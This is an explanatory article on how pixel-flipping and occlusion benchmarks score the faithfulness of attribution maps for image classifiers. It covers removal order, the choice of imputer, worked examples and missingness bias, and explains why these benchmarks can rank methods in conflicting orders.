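# Pixel-Flipping and Occlusion Tests of Explanation Faithfulness, and Why Their Rankings Conflict

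## What attribution maps claim and why they need a test

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "goldfish" or "tabby cat". It doesn't explain the scores. Explainable AI is the field that studies how such models arrive at their outputs, and its researchers have developed many methods that trace a score back to the pixels and display the result as a coloured map over the picture. These methods often produce different maps for the same picture. Pixel-flipping is a common way to choose between methods. An experimenter removes the pixels that a map marks as important, step by step, and records the model's output after each step. If the map marks the right pixels, the output should fall quickly. The result depends on how the experimenter removes the pixels and in what order, so different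 choices can produce contradictory rankings of the same methods.

### One image and one class score

Consider a photograph from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, that contains a Pomeranian dog and a ball. Their network had learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its most probable label for this picture is "pomeranian". An attribution for that output assigns a number to every pixel, or to every patch of neighbouring pixels (a superpixel), stating how much it contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wrote the idea as a sum:

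$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score for image $x$ and $R_d$ is the relevance of pixel $d$. A positive $R_d$ counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

An image has a different attribution map for each class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard network, also detected a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep in the flock, which suggested that the network had seen few black sheep in training. Such a map is useful in practice because it can expose an error and hint at its cause, but only if it is correct about the network.

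### The methods that the benchmarks rank

Several common methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image its gradient acts as the weights. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of its gradient across the three colour channels. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a saliency map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) raises the more basic objection that the gradient shows which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, not which parts of the picture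 are evidence for a car.

Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) argues that a feature deserves a high score if it differs from a reference value and the model is sensitive to it. When the reference is zero, that difference is the pixel value. The method's weakness is that gradients in deep networks can change abruptly from one point to the next. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) attributes the maps' noise and poor benchmark results to this effect.

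Integrated gradients reduces the dependence on a single point. It follows a straight path from a reference image $\tilde{x}$, often a black one, to the actual image $x$, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \left[\nabla f(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x}))\right]_i \, dt$$

If the model's output at the reference is zero, the scores add up exactly to $f(x)$.

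Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, without using gradients. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes a share $a_i w_{ik} / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ of $R_k$ to each neuron $i$ in the layer below, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores again add up to the output. This basic rule becomes unstable when the denominator approaches zero, so researchers use modified versions, and "LRP" in a benchmark means LRP with a particular set of rules. LRP is also fast, and in their review Samek and colleagues measured about 204 LRP maps per second on the VGG-16 network, against 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

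Sliding-window occlusion, the slowest of those three, needs no access to the network's internals. The experimenter covers one patch at a time, reruns the classifier and takes the drop in the score as that patch's relevance. PredDiff (prediction difference) also removes one feature at a time, but averages the output over many replacements that are likely given the rest of the picture, so the result does not depend on a single grey square. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf and Cohen, 2016) presented an early method in this line of work, which highlights the image regions that activate a network's nodes.

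Removing features one at a time has a blind spot. Suppose that either of two patches is enough for the network to recognise a dog. Covering one of them changes nothing, because the other remains, and so both receive a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of features. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, $S$ a subset with $s$ members, and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

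$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The bracket is the gain in output from adding feature $i$ to an image that already shows $S$. The factor in front makes the expression an average of this gain over all orders of uncovering the features, starting from a fully covered image. In the example, let the output be 1 if at least one of the two patches is visible and 0 otherwise. Uncovering the first patch raises the output by 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before the second patch, and by 0 in the other half. Each patch therefore receives ½, and the two scores add up to the full output.

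Evaluating every subset takes a lot of computation. With 25 superpixels there are $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, subsets for each feature, so practical implementations sample from them. The Shapley value is provably the only one to satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms, but the proof takes $v$ as given. For an image, defining $v$ requires choosing what the classifier receives in place of a hidden feature. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point out that each choice leads to its own set of Shapley values.

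### Why there is no answer key

In most of machine learning, researchers can settle such disputes by comparing the output with the correct answer, but for attributions that answer is generally unavailable. The review by Samek and colleagues explains that an expert would need to understand how the network decides before writing down the correct attribution, and the explanation was supposed to provide that understanding. Some researchers build synthetic datasets in which they know the relevant features in advance. These are useful, but a network trained on them may still reach the right label in a way its designers did not intend, and the results may not carry over to photographs.

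Human judgement is a common substitute. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues used this measure only as a supplement, and explained its flaw. If a network recognises a car partly by the road underneath, a correct map should mark the road, but it would score a miss if its highest value fell there. Bach and colleagues found a similar case in their own maps, where some of the evidence for a tabby cat lay in the road surface beneath it, which resembled the cat's fur in colour and texture.

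Sometimes the decisive pixels are not part of any object. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 in the blank space on its left, where an 8 would have strokes. Samek and colleagues use this comparison to illustrate that a map marking the whole digit will look sensible to most viewers but fail to explain why the network answered 3.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is the degree to which it matches what a person would expect to see. A map can have either without the other, and the cases where it has only one tend to be the ones that matter. For instance, a model may base a diagnosis from a medical image on artefacts of image quality. A faithful map of that model would be implausible to a pathologist, and that would make it valuable. The quality of the classifier also affects the comparison. Samek and colleagues note that a classifier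 that behaves randomly will have random heatmaps, which is not a fault of the attribution method.

Researchers have proposed many criteria in response, including formal axioms, overlap with detected objects and the entropy of the map. Maess and colleagues surveyed these criteria and concluded that it is often unclear which aspect of quality each one measures. Pixel-flipping has the advantage of a direct link to faithfulness because it tests the model itself. If the model relied on certain pixels, removing them should affect its output.

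### Occlusion as explanation and occlusion as test

Occlusion, the removal of image regions, can be used either to produce an attribution or to test one, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

The paper by Zeiler and Fergus contains both. They moved a grey square across the photograph of the Pomeranian and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. These probabilities, plotted by position, form an attribution map. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden but the ball in view, the network's top label changed to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus also used the experiment to check a separate technique, which projects the activity inside the network back onto the image. When the square covered the region that this projection displayed, the corresponding activity fell, and they took this as confirmation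 that the projection was genuine.

A pixel-flipping test removes parts of an image to evaluate an attribution map. The map may come from any method, including one that never removes anything, and the experimenter uses it only to decide the order of removal. The removals accumulate, whereas sliding-window occlusion restores each patch before removing the next.

An occlusion-based test may favour an occlusion-based method, because both rely on hiding pixels and measuring the model's response. RISE, for example, dims random parts of the image towards zero and gives a pixel a high score if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated these maps partly by setting pixels to a constant value and measuring the fall in probability. This similarity doesn't invalidate their results, but it leaves unclear how much of RISE's advantage comes from it.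 Blücher and colleagues examined this effect for Shapley values by varying the imputer, the rule that fills the removed regions. The Shapley values performed best when they used the same imputer as the test, but they stayed ahead of PredDiff and LRP even with a different one, so the match accounts for only part of their lead.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

Pixel-flipping is named after what Bach and colleagues did to images from MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. They rescaled the pixels to run from −1 (white) to 1 (black) and flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1, which turns black into white and the reverse. They computed LRP maps for 1,011 threes and 983 fours and flipped the highest-scoring pixels first. The score for the correct digit fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. The score fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance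 was close to zero. They called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and acknowledged that digits mildly favoured their method. They also foresaw a problem with photographs, whose pixels have no natural opposite, unlike those in MNIST, which are nearly all black or white. They observed that a grey box may hide a flower well enough but will not effectively hide a grey road or the fur of a koala.

Samek and colleagues, a group that included most of the same researchers, extended the test to colour photographs later that year. Instead of flipping single pixels, they replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, working through the 100 most relevant regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area. They compared saliency, LRP and the projection technique of Zeiler and Fergus on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, with a random order of removal as the baseline. LRP performed best on all three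 datasets. On SUN397, saliency did worse than the random order, which the researchers attributed to the classifier having been trained on a different collection of images.

The researchers who introduced LRP had thus also designed the test on which it scored best. They addressed this in the paper, arguing that the test assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance, which does not depend on how LRP works. This seems fair, but the random filling may still have suited one method better than another, and checking that would require more than one choice of filling.

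Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the form of the test that many later papers use. Their "deletion" measure removes the most important pixels first, and their "insertion" measure adds pixels in the same order to an image that starts out blurred. Both measures became standard in papers that introduce a new attribution method, and these papers usually report results for a single set-up.

Blücher and colleagues ranked saliency, LRP and integrated gradients in four set-ups. They filled the removed regions with content either taken from random training images or generated by a diffusion model, and removed either the most or the least influential features first. LRP ranked above saliency in all four set-ups, but integrated gradients ranked first in two and last in the other two.

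## How a pixel-flipping test computes a score

Integrated gradients moved from first place to last while its maps stayed the same, so the test must have caused the change. The score depends on each of several decisions the experimenter makes when running the test.

### The procedure

A pixel-flipping test needs a trained classifier, an image, and an attribution map for the class the classifier assigns to the image.

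1. Sort the features (pixels or superpixels) by their attribution scores.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the score of its top class.
3. Remove the first feature in the order, or the first batch of features, and put some replacement content in its place.
4. Run the classifier again and record the score of the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, leaving the earlier removals in place, until nothing remains or until a stopping point chosen in advance.
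6. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of features removed and take the area under the curve.

The class in step 4 stays fixed even if the classifier's top prediction changes during the test. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the visible part of a picture happens to be oval and the rest is a plain colour, so a classifier may predict "balloon" with high confidence. That confidence doesn't measure how much evidence for "goldfish" is left. The test also uses the predicted class rather than the correct one, so it can run on unlabelled images.

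In symbols, let $v(S)$ again be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are visible, and let $K_s$ be the set of features still visible after $s$ of the $n$ features have gone. The area is then the average height of the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{s=0}^{n} v(K_s)$$

Papers differ slightly in how they compute this average. Blücher and colleagues divide the same sum by $n$ in their preprint. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) drop the starting point of the curve and average the rest. Neither variant affects a ranking, because the change is the same for every map of a given image, but areas from different papers are not directly comparable.

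The result from one image is weak evidence about a method, so researchers combine the results from many. Most take the mean. Maess and colleagues report the median over 100 images, which keeps a few images with very large outputs from dominating the result.

The number of model runs required limits how few pixels a test can remove at a time. A standard 224 × 224 ImageNet input has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one by one would take more than fifty thousand runs for each map. Experimenters therefore remove superpixels or batches of pixels. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) masks another 5% of the pixels at each step, which takes about twenty runs. Even coarse tests can be slow. In their 2015 experiments, Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, but they had to repeat each run ten times because they filled the regions randomly, and two configurations on 5,040 images took a 20-core workstation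 about 36 hours.

### Most influential first, least influential first

Step 1 leaves open which end of the order to start from, and researchers use both.

MIF ("most influential first") removes the highest-scored features first. If the map is right, the output falls sharply early on and the area under its curve is small, so a smaller area is better. Samek and colleagues called this order MoRF ("most relevant first"), and the deletion measure of Petsiuk and colleagues also uses it. LIF ("least influential first"), which other papers call LeRF, removes the lowest-scored features first. With a good map, the important features are removed last and the output stays high for longer, so a larger area is better.

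Samek and colleagues did not report the area under the MIF curve but the area over it, which they called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). For one image and $L$ removal steps it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals. They then average over the dataset. The first term in the bracket doesn't depend on the map, so AOPC equals the original output minus the area under the same stretch of curve. A higher AOPC and a lower MIF are the same finding, provided that both stop at the same step.

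Insertion starts from an empty image and adds features in descending order of importance, which makes it LIF run in reverse rather than a third kind of test. Suppose an image has 25 superpixels. After LIF has removed the 20 lowest-scored ones, the 5 highest-scored remain visible and the other 20 contain replacement content. Insertion produces the same image after adding its first 5 superpixels. The two tests therefore produce the same images in opposite order, and the areas under their curves are equal.

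The argument holds only if the replacement content is the same in both series and depends only on which features are hidden. Schinagl and colleagues define deletion and insertion with one shared reference image, so their insertion score is strictly a LIF score. Petsiuk and colleagues used two imputers. They inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the picture, because blur has no sharp edges that might suggest a false object, and they deleted pixels by setting them to a constant, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Their two scores therefore differ in both order and imputer, so if a method does well on deletion and badly on insertion, either difference could be responsible.

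The preprint by Blücher and colleagues mislabels the two measures in equation 3, which marks MIF as "higher better" and LIF as "lower better". The labels are correctly the other way round in its diagram of the two curves and in equation 4, which defines a method's gain as the amount by which MIF falls below the random level or LIF rises above it. The notation may explain the error, because the preprint's area formula, read literally, evaluates the model with the leading features kept, while the text describes removing them. The paper later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the labels in that version are also worth checking before implementing the measures from it.

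### A worked example with three features

With three features, we can write down every image the test could produce. Suppose a classifier gives its original class the following scores when only the listed features are visible.

| Visible features | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.65 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

Two attribution maps agree that A matters most. Explanation 1 ranks the features A, B, C, and Explanation 2 ranks them A, C, B.

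To compute the MIF score of Explanation 1, the experimenter removes A, then B, then C. The visible sets are ABC, BC, C and the empty set, with scores 1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The MIF score is the mean of these four numbers, 0.425. For LIF, the experimenter removes C, then B, then A, which gives scores of 1, 0.65, 0.6 and 0. The same steps produce the scores of Explanation 2.

| | MIF curve | MIF (lower is better) | LIF curve | LIF (higher is better) |
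|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 (A, B, C) | 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.425 | 1, 0.65, 0.6, 0 | 0.5625 |
| Explanation 2 (A, C, B) | 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.525 | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.625 |

Explanation 1 wins on MIF and Explanation 2 wins on LIF. The model, the image and the imputer are the same in both columns.

The conflict arises because the features interact. B largely duplicates A, so it is worth 0.5 alone but adds only 0.05 when A is present. C complements A and is worth 0.1 alone but adds 0.3 when A is present. MIF removes A first. B then keeps the score up, so removing B next lowers it fastest. LIF keeps A until the end, so removing B before C keeps the score higher, because B adds little to what A already supplies.

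Of the six possible rankings of three features, none has an MIF below 0.425 or an LIF above 0.625. Each explanation is therefore the best possible under one measure, and no ranking is best under both.

Existing attribution methods produce both rankings. Sliding-window occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full image, which lowers the score by 0.4 for A, 0.35 for C and 0.1 for B, the order of Explanation 2. Adding one feature at a time to the empty image raises the score by 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, the order of Explanation 1. Blücher and colleagues include a method of this second kind, ArchAttribute, in their benchmark. Shapley values average over all the stages between these two extremes and come to about 0.49 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.22 for C, which in this case is the same order as Explanation 1. A researcher would therefore conclude that simple occlusion was more faithful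 than Shapley values if they tested only with LIF, and the reverse if they tested only with MIF.

The disagreement disappears if the features don't interact. Suppose that each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else is visible. The features that MIF leaves visible after $k$ removals and those that LIF leaves visible after $n-k$ removals together make up the whole image, with no overlap. Their two outputs must then add up to $v(N) + v(\emptyset)$, the output for the full image plus the output for the empty one. This is true at every step, so the two areas have the same sum:

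$$\text{MIF} + \text{LIF} = v(N) + v(\emptyset)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every map, so any map that lowers MIF must raise LIF by an equal amount. Blücher and colleagues cite a related 2023 result by Hama and colleagues that both measures have the same optimum for an additive model. The sums in the example above are 0.9875 and 1.15, and they differ only because of interaction. Photographs contain a lot of duplicated evidence, such as a dog's two ears, so there is little reason to expect a deep network to be additive.

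### The random-order score

An MIF of 0.525 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is the random-order score, the area that a map with no information would get on average. In the example, the mean score is 1 with all three features visible, (0.65 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.717 with two, (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4 with one, and 0 with none. The random-order score is the mean of these four values, about 0.529.

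The chance score is 0.529 on both MIF and LIF, because reversing a random order gives another random order. Explanation 2 scores 0.525 on MIF, barely better than chance, but it is the best possible ranking on LIF, where it beats chance by 0.096. Its MIF score alone would make it look almost worthless.

Experimenters cannot run every order on a real image, so they sample random ones. The random-order score depends on the model, the image and how the experimenter removes features, but not on any attribution map. Changing the removal method can change the score considerably.

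### Smaller choices that move the score

Papers tend to mention the following settings in a single line or specify them only in the code. Any of them can change a score, and some can change a ranking.

The score depends on which output the experimenter records. Petsiuk and colleagues record the class probability, which lies between 0 and 1, as do Blücher and colleagues. Other researchers record the logit, the unbounded score the network computes just before converting its outputs to probabilities. Maess and colleagues allow for logits in their definition, and some of their areas are as high as 5.10, whereas an average of probabilities cannot exceed 1.

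The two scales can disagree because probabilities saturate. In a two-class classifier where the rival class always has a logit of 0, a logit of 8 for the original class gives a probability of 0.9997, and a logit of 4 still gives 0.982, so halving the logit barely changes the probability. Suppose one map produces the logits 8, 4, 4, 0 as features are removed, and another produces 8, 8, 1, 0. The first map has the lower mean logit, 4 against 4.25, and wins on MIF, but the second wins if the logits are converted to probabilities, because the means are then about 0.87 and 0.81. Probabilities also depend on the other classes, so a removal that strengthens a rival lowers the original class's probability even if its own logit is unchanged.

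The step size matters because the test removes all the features in a batch at once, so their order within the batch does not affect the score. A 5% step on a 224 × 224 image removes about 2,500 pixels at a time. Superpixels have a similar effect. To test a map with one value per pixel, Blücher and colleagues average the values inside each superpixel and rank the averages, so the test evaluates a coarser map than the explanation method produced.

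The experimenter must also decide whether to rank features by signed or absolute scores. In a signed ranking, features with negative scores count as the least influential, so LIF removes them first, and the output may rise. An absolute ranking puts strong evidence against the class near the top, next to strong evidence for it, and the least influential features are those with scores close to zero. Bach and colleagues used the absolute definition of "least influential" when they flipped the pixels with near-zero scores in their digits.

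Using 25 superpixels, Blücher and colleagues measured the effect of taking absolute values on a score that combines both removal orders and gives a random map zero on average. Input times gradient scored 0.05 with signed values, little better than random, and 0.19 with absolute ones. Averaging within superpixels may partly explain the gap, since noisy positive and negative values cancel out if they keep their signs. Integrated gradients hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.24. Saliency, which scored 0.25, always uses absolute values, so comparing it with signed input times gradient partly compares the two conventions.

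The last of these choices is when to stop. In 2015, Samek and colleagues justified stopping early by saying that the order of the irrelevant regions is unimportant. Maess and colleagues stopped after 5% of the features. Stopping early restricts the test to a map's highest-ranked features, which can hide real differences between maps. In the three-feature example, the two explanations get the same MIF score after one removal because both rank A first.

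A pixel-flipping test can also reward a method for removing pixels that mislead the network but leave the object recognisable to a person. In experiments for their review, Samek and colleagues found that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in the score, after which its curve levelled off. Occlusion and LRP brought the score down more steadily. When integrated gradients was used to remove 10% of the pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the network lost most of its confidence in the class, although the dog looked almost intact to a human viewer. Samek and colleagues interpret this to mean that integrated gradients finds the pixels to which the network is most sensitive but not the whole pattern it recognises. On this view, the first removals create an adversarial example, an image altered in a way that misleads the network but not a person. A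 test that stops at 10% therefore favours integrated gradients more than a longer test, which also counts the plateau.

Stopping early doesn't always help integrated gradients, however, so the method's name and the stopping point are not enough to predict the result. With their 5% limit on ImageNet, Maess and colleagues measured a median area of 5.03 for integrated gradients, worse than the 4.81 of both LRP and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The comparison was not quite even, because they reported LRP and SmoothGrad at their best parameter settings, while integrated gradients had only one setting. The two studies also computed integrated gradients differently, since Samek and colleagues averaged over several random starting points near zero, while Maess and colleagues used one black reference image.

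### What the order leaves out

The procedure uses the attribution scores only to order the features in step 1, so any two maps that produce the same order get the same MIF and LIF. For example, a map that gives A, B and C the values 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22 gets the same MIF and LIF as one that gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, although the second map assigns almost no importance to B and C.

Schinagl and colleagues used the fact that deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the features to train a network to produce maps that do well on both measures. Sorting is a problem for gradient descent because a small change in a score usually leaves the order as it was and then suddenly swaps two features, so they replaced the sort with a smooth approximation. Such a network is fast, but its good deletion and insertion scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they would be for a method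 designed without these measures, because it was trained to do well on them. During training, the researchers also had to guard against artefacts that exploit single pixels, which suggests that a map can score well for reasons unrelated to the content of the picture.

A different family of tests uses the magnitudes of the attributions. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes a fixed number of features at a time and compares the sum of their attributions with the drop in the output. In the example, removing B and C together lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, a drop of 0.4. Their attributions sum to 0.51 in the first of the two maps above and 0.02 in the second, so the first is much closer. Pixel-flipping would give both maps the same score. However, sensitivity-n requires attributions on the same scale as the model's output. Saliency maps, for instance, are not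 on that scale, although they may still rank the features well.

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a score that keeps the stepwise removal but uses the magnitudes of the attributions as well as their order. It measures how closely those magnitudes follow the model's response as pixels are removed. In the paper's own experiments, the score was 4 times more sensitive to changes in the attributions than existing metrics and 1.6 times more stable when the imputer changed, which still leaves most of the dependence on the imputer.

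## How features are removed from an image

Every step of a pixel-flipping test requires $v(S)$, the network's output for a partly hidden image. A standard image network needs a value for every pixel, so the experimenter has to fill in the hidden pixels. The output then depends on the fill values as well as on the pixels that remain.

Most of the classifiers in these benchmarks are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image and multiply each pixel value by a weight. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that an experimenter cannot leave a "hole" for such a network to skip, because the calculation requires a number at every position. By contrast, text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so an experimenter can simply delete a word, as Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful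 Interpretable Representations*.

Setting the pixels to zero doesn't solve the problem, even though zero times any weight is zero. Zero is a colour, often black, and a black patch beside bright pixels creates an edge that the network can detect. Many networks also add constants to their calculations, so a zero input doesn't produce a zero response. Jain and colleagues conclude that black is a largely arbitrary choice.

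### Marginal and conditional imputers

Blücher and colleagues define this output as an average over the content that the imputer might put in the gap:

$$f_c(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim q}\left[f_c(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $x_S$ is the visible part of the image, $X_{\bar S}$ is the content inserted in the hidden part, $f_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$, and $q$ is the distribution from which the imputer draws. A deterministic imputer always inserts the same content, so one model run is enough. A probabilistic imputer gives a different result on each draw, and the computation needed for averaging grows in proportion to the number of draws.

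A marginal imputer uses $q = p(X_{\bar S})$ and inserts content typical of the dataset, whatever the visible part shows. A conditional imputer uses $q = p(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ and inserts content that is likely given the visible part.

Marginal and conditional filling can give very different results. Suppose the left half of a photograph shows a dog's head and the experimenter hides the right half, which shows its body. Across the dataset, the right half contains a dog's body 10% of the time, but this rises to 90% when the left half shows a dog's head. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a head with a body and 0.60 for a head next to anything else. The marginal prediction is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635, and the conditional prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. Hiding the body therefore lowers the output by 0.315 with marginal filling and by only 0.035 with conditional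 filling.

Both numbers are valid. In the conditional prediction, the body is nearly redundant because the head already implies it, while the marginal prediction removes the dependence between the two halves. Blücher and colleagues note that the conditional form follows exactly from the rules of probability, and that the marginal form is easier to sample and allows causal interpretations. That exactness requires the true distribution of natural images, which practical conditional imputers only approximate, some of them crudely.

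### What five imputers insert

Blücher and colleagues compared five imputers, which range from a single flat colour to a modern image generator.

| Imputer | Type | What it inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | marginal, deterministic | the average colour of the dataset |
| Training set | marginal, probabilistic | content from a random training image |
| Histogram | conditional, probabilistic | a flat colour drawn from the colours in the image |
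| cv2 | conditional, deterministic | a continuation of the surrounding pixels |
| Diffusion | conditional, probabilistic | new content from a generative model |

The mean imputer produces flat patches of average colour that rarely occur in photographs. Several patches together form a pattern that a network may classify as an object, such as a checkerboard. A patch also does little to hide an object of similar colour, a problem that Bach and colleagues foresaw with grey roads and koalas.

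Training-set filling replaces the removed regions with pieces of real photographs, so it avoids flat patches. But the pieces do not match the rest of the image and may contain evidence for another class. Blücher and colleagues found that the pieces quickly lowered the model's confidence in the original class, even though part of the original image was still visible. The score may therefore fall more because of the added content than because of the removed features.

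The histogram imputer is conditional only in that its colour comes from the same image. It does not use the gap's location, so it may put a patch of sky blue in the middle of a lawn. It may also sample the colour of the object that the experimenter is trying to hide.

The cv2 imputer, named after a module of the OpenCV library, extends the surrounding colours into the gap. This works well for small gaps, although the result can sometimes resemble the original content too closely to count as removing it. Large gaps turn into a smear with no recognisable content.

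A diffusion model, a neural network that generates realistic pictures, can fill the gap to match its surroundings without being told the class. The results look the most natural of the five, but the model may paint a different object, which adds evidence for a rival class. It may also repaint what the experimenter removed, such as a dog's head, so that the removal appears to have no effect. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that a plausible-looking image from a generative model may still lie outside the distribution of the training data. They also question whether an explanation is reasonable if it rests on features that were replaced with synthetic content instead of removed. Diffusion filling is also slow, which is a problem when a test needs many filled images.

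### Removing patches inside a vision transformer

Some networks don't need an imputer. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens. The later layers use self-attention, which can process any number of tokens, so the network can run with some patches left out.

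Jain and colleagues used this property to remove regions directly. They divide the image into tokens, delete those in the hidden region, and pass the rest to the self-attention layers with their original positions. If a region doesn't line up with the 16 × 16 grid, they delete every token it touches, which removes slightly more of the image than intended.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives several examples in which vision transformers correctly classified partly hidden images when the hidden tokens were dropped, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, assigned the masked versions to plausible but incorrect classes. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

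Dropping tokens also provides a reference for judging imputers. Blücher and colleagues compared five imputers with token dropping on a ViT and found that diffusion filling matched it most closely, in both the model's confidence and its internal activations. They took this as an argument for diffusion. The agreement is striking because the two techniques have little in common, but it was found in only one kind of network. Token dropping also can't be used to test maps of a ResNet.

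### Region size, region shape and training

Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so hiding one removes very little. Experimenters therefore usually hide superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels, and must choose how to divide the image into them. The simplest option is a grid of squares, which is the same for every image. SLIC, a standard segmentation algorithm, groups nearby pixels of similar colour, so the borders partly follow the edges in the image. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a neural network that outlines whole objects or their parts.

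Blücher and colleagues used between 25 and 5,000 superpixels per image. On a 224 × 224 input, 25 superpixels average about 2,000 pixels each, and 5,000 average about 10.

The best region size depends on the imputer. When Blücher and colleagues hid the same fraction of the image with mean, histogram or training-set filling, the model stayed more confident if the regions were few and large, because many small patches create many artificial edges. With cv2 and diffusion inpainting, small regions worked better because more of the original image remained near each gap. The effect of shape also depended on the imputer. Object-shaped SAM regions kept confidence higher with the three simpler imputers, but the two inpainting methods had difficulty blending such regions into their surroundings. The choice of imputer mattered more than either size or shape.

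The model's training also affects the result. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. The standard version quickly lost confidence as mean-coloured patches covered the image. The other was trained with a newer procedure that alters the training images in elaborate ways, and it still identified the correct class with confidence when much of the image was covered. The researchers concluded that it had learned to ignore uninformative flat patches. An imputer that works well for one network may therefore work badly for another with the same architecture, and a person cannot tell whether it works by looking at the filled image.

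### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier learns from complete photographs, so its output may be unreliable for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training data. Its confidence can still be high for such an input. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a classifier of handwritten digits made a prediction with 91% confidence for an image of random noise.

A partly filled photograph is less extreme than noise, but it raises the same doubt about a pixel-flipping curve. If the score falls after ten removals, the network may have lost evidence for the class, or the altered picture may be unlike those it was trained on. A high score is also ambiguous, because a network can be confident for reasons unrelated to the remaining pixels. Pixel-flipping scores are nevertheless interpreted as if every change were caused by the missing features.

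### Missingness bias

Some of these errors follow a pattern. Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for a shift in predictions caused by the look of the filled regions. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they covered. These labels make some sense for an image full of black squares. A small vision transformer with the same patches dropped classified the photograph as a flatworm or, in one case, a sea slug.

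They then measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing 16 × 16 patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. When they blacked out half of each image at random, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, far too often. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which should have had little effect. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The vision transformer kept its original predictions much longer, and when they did change, it tended to switch to a related class.

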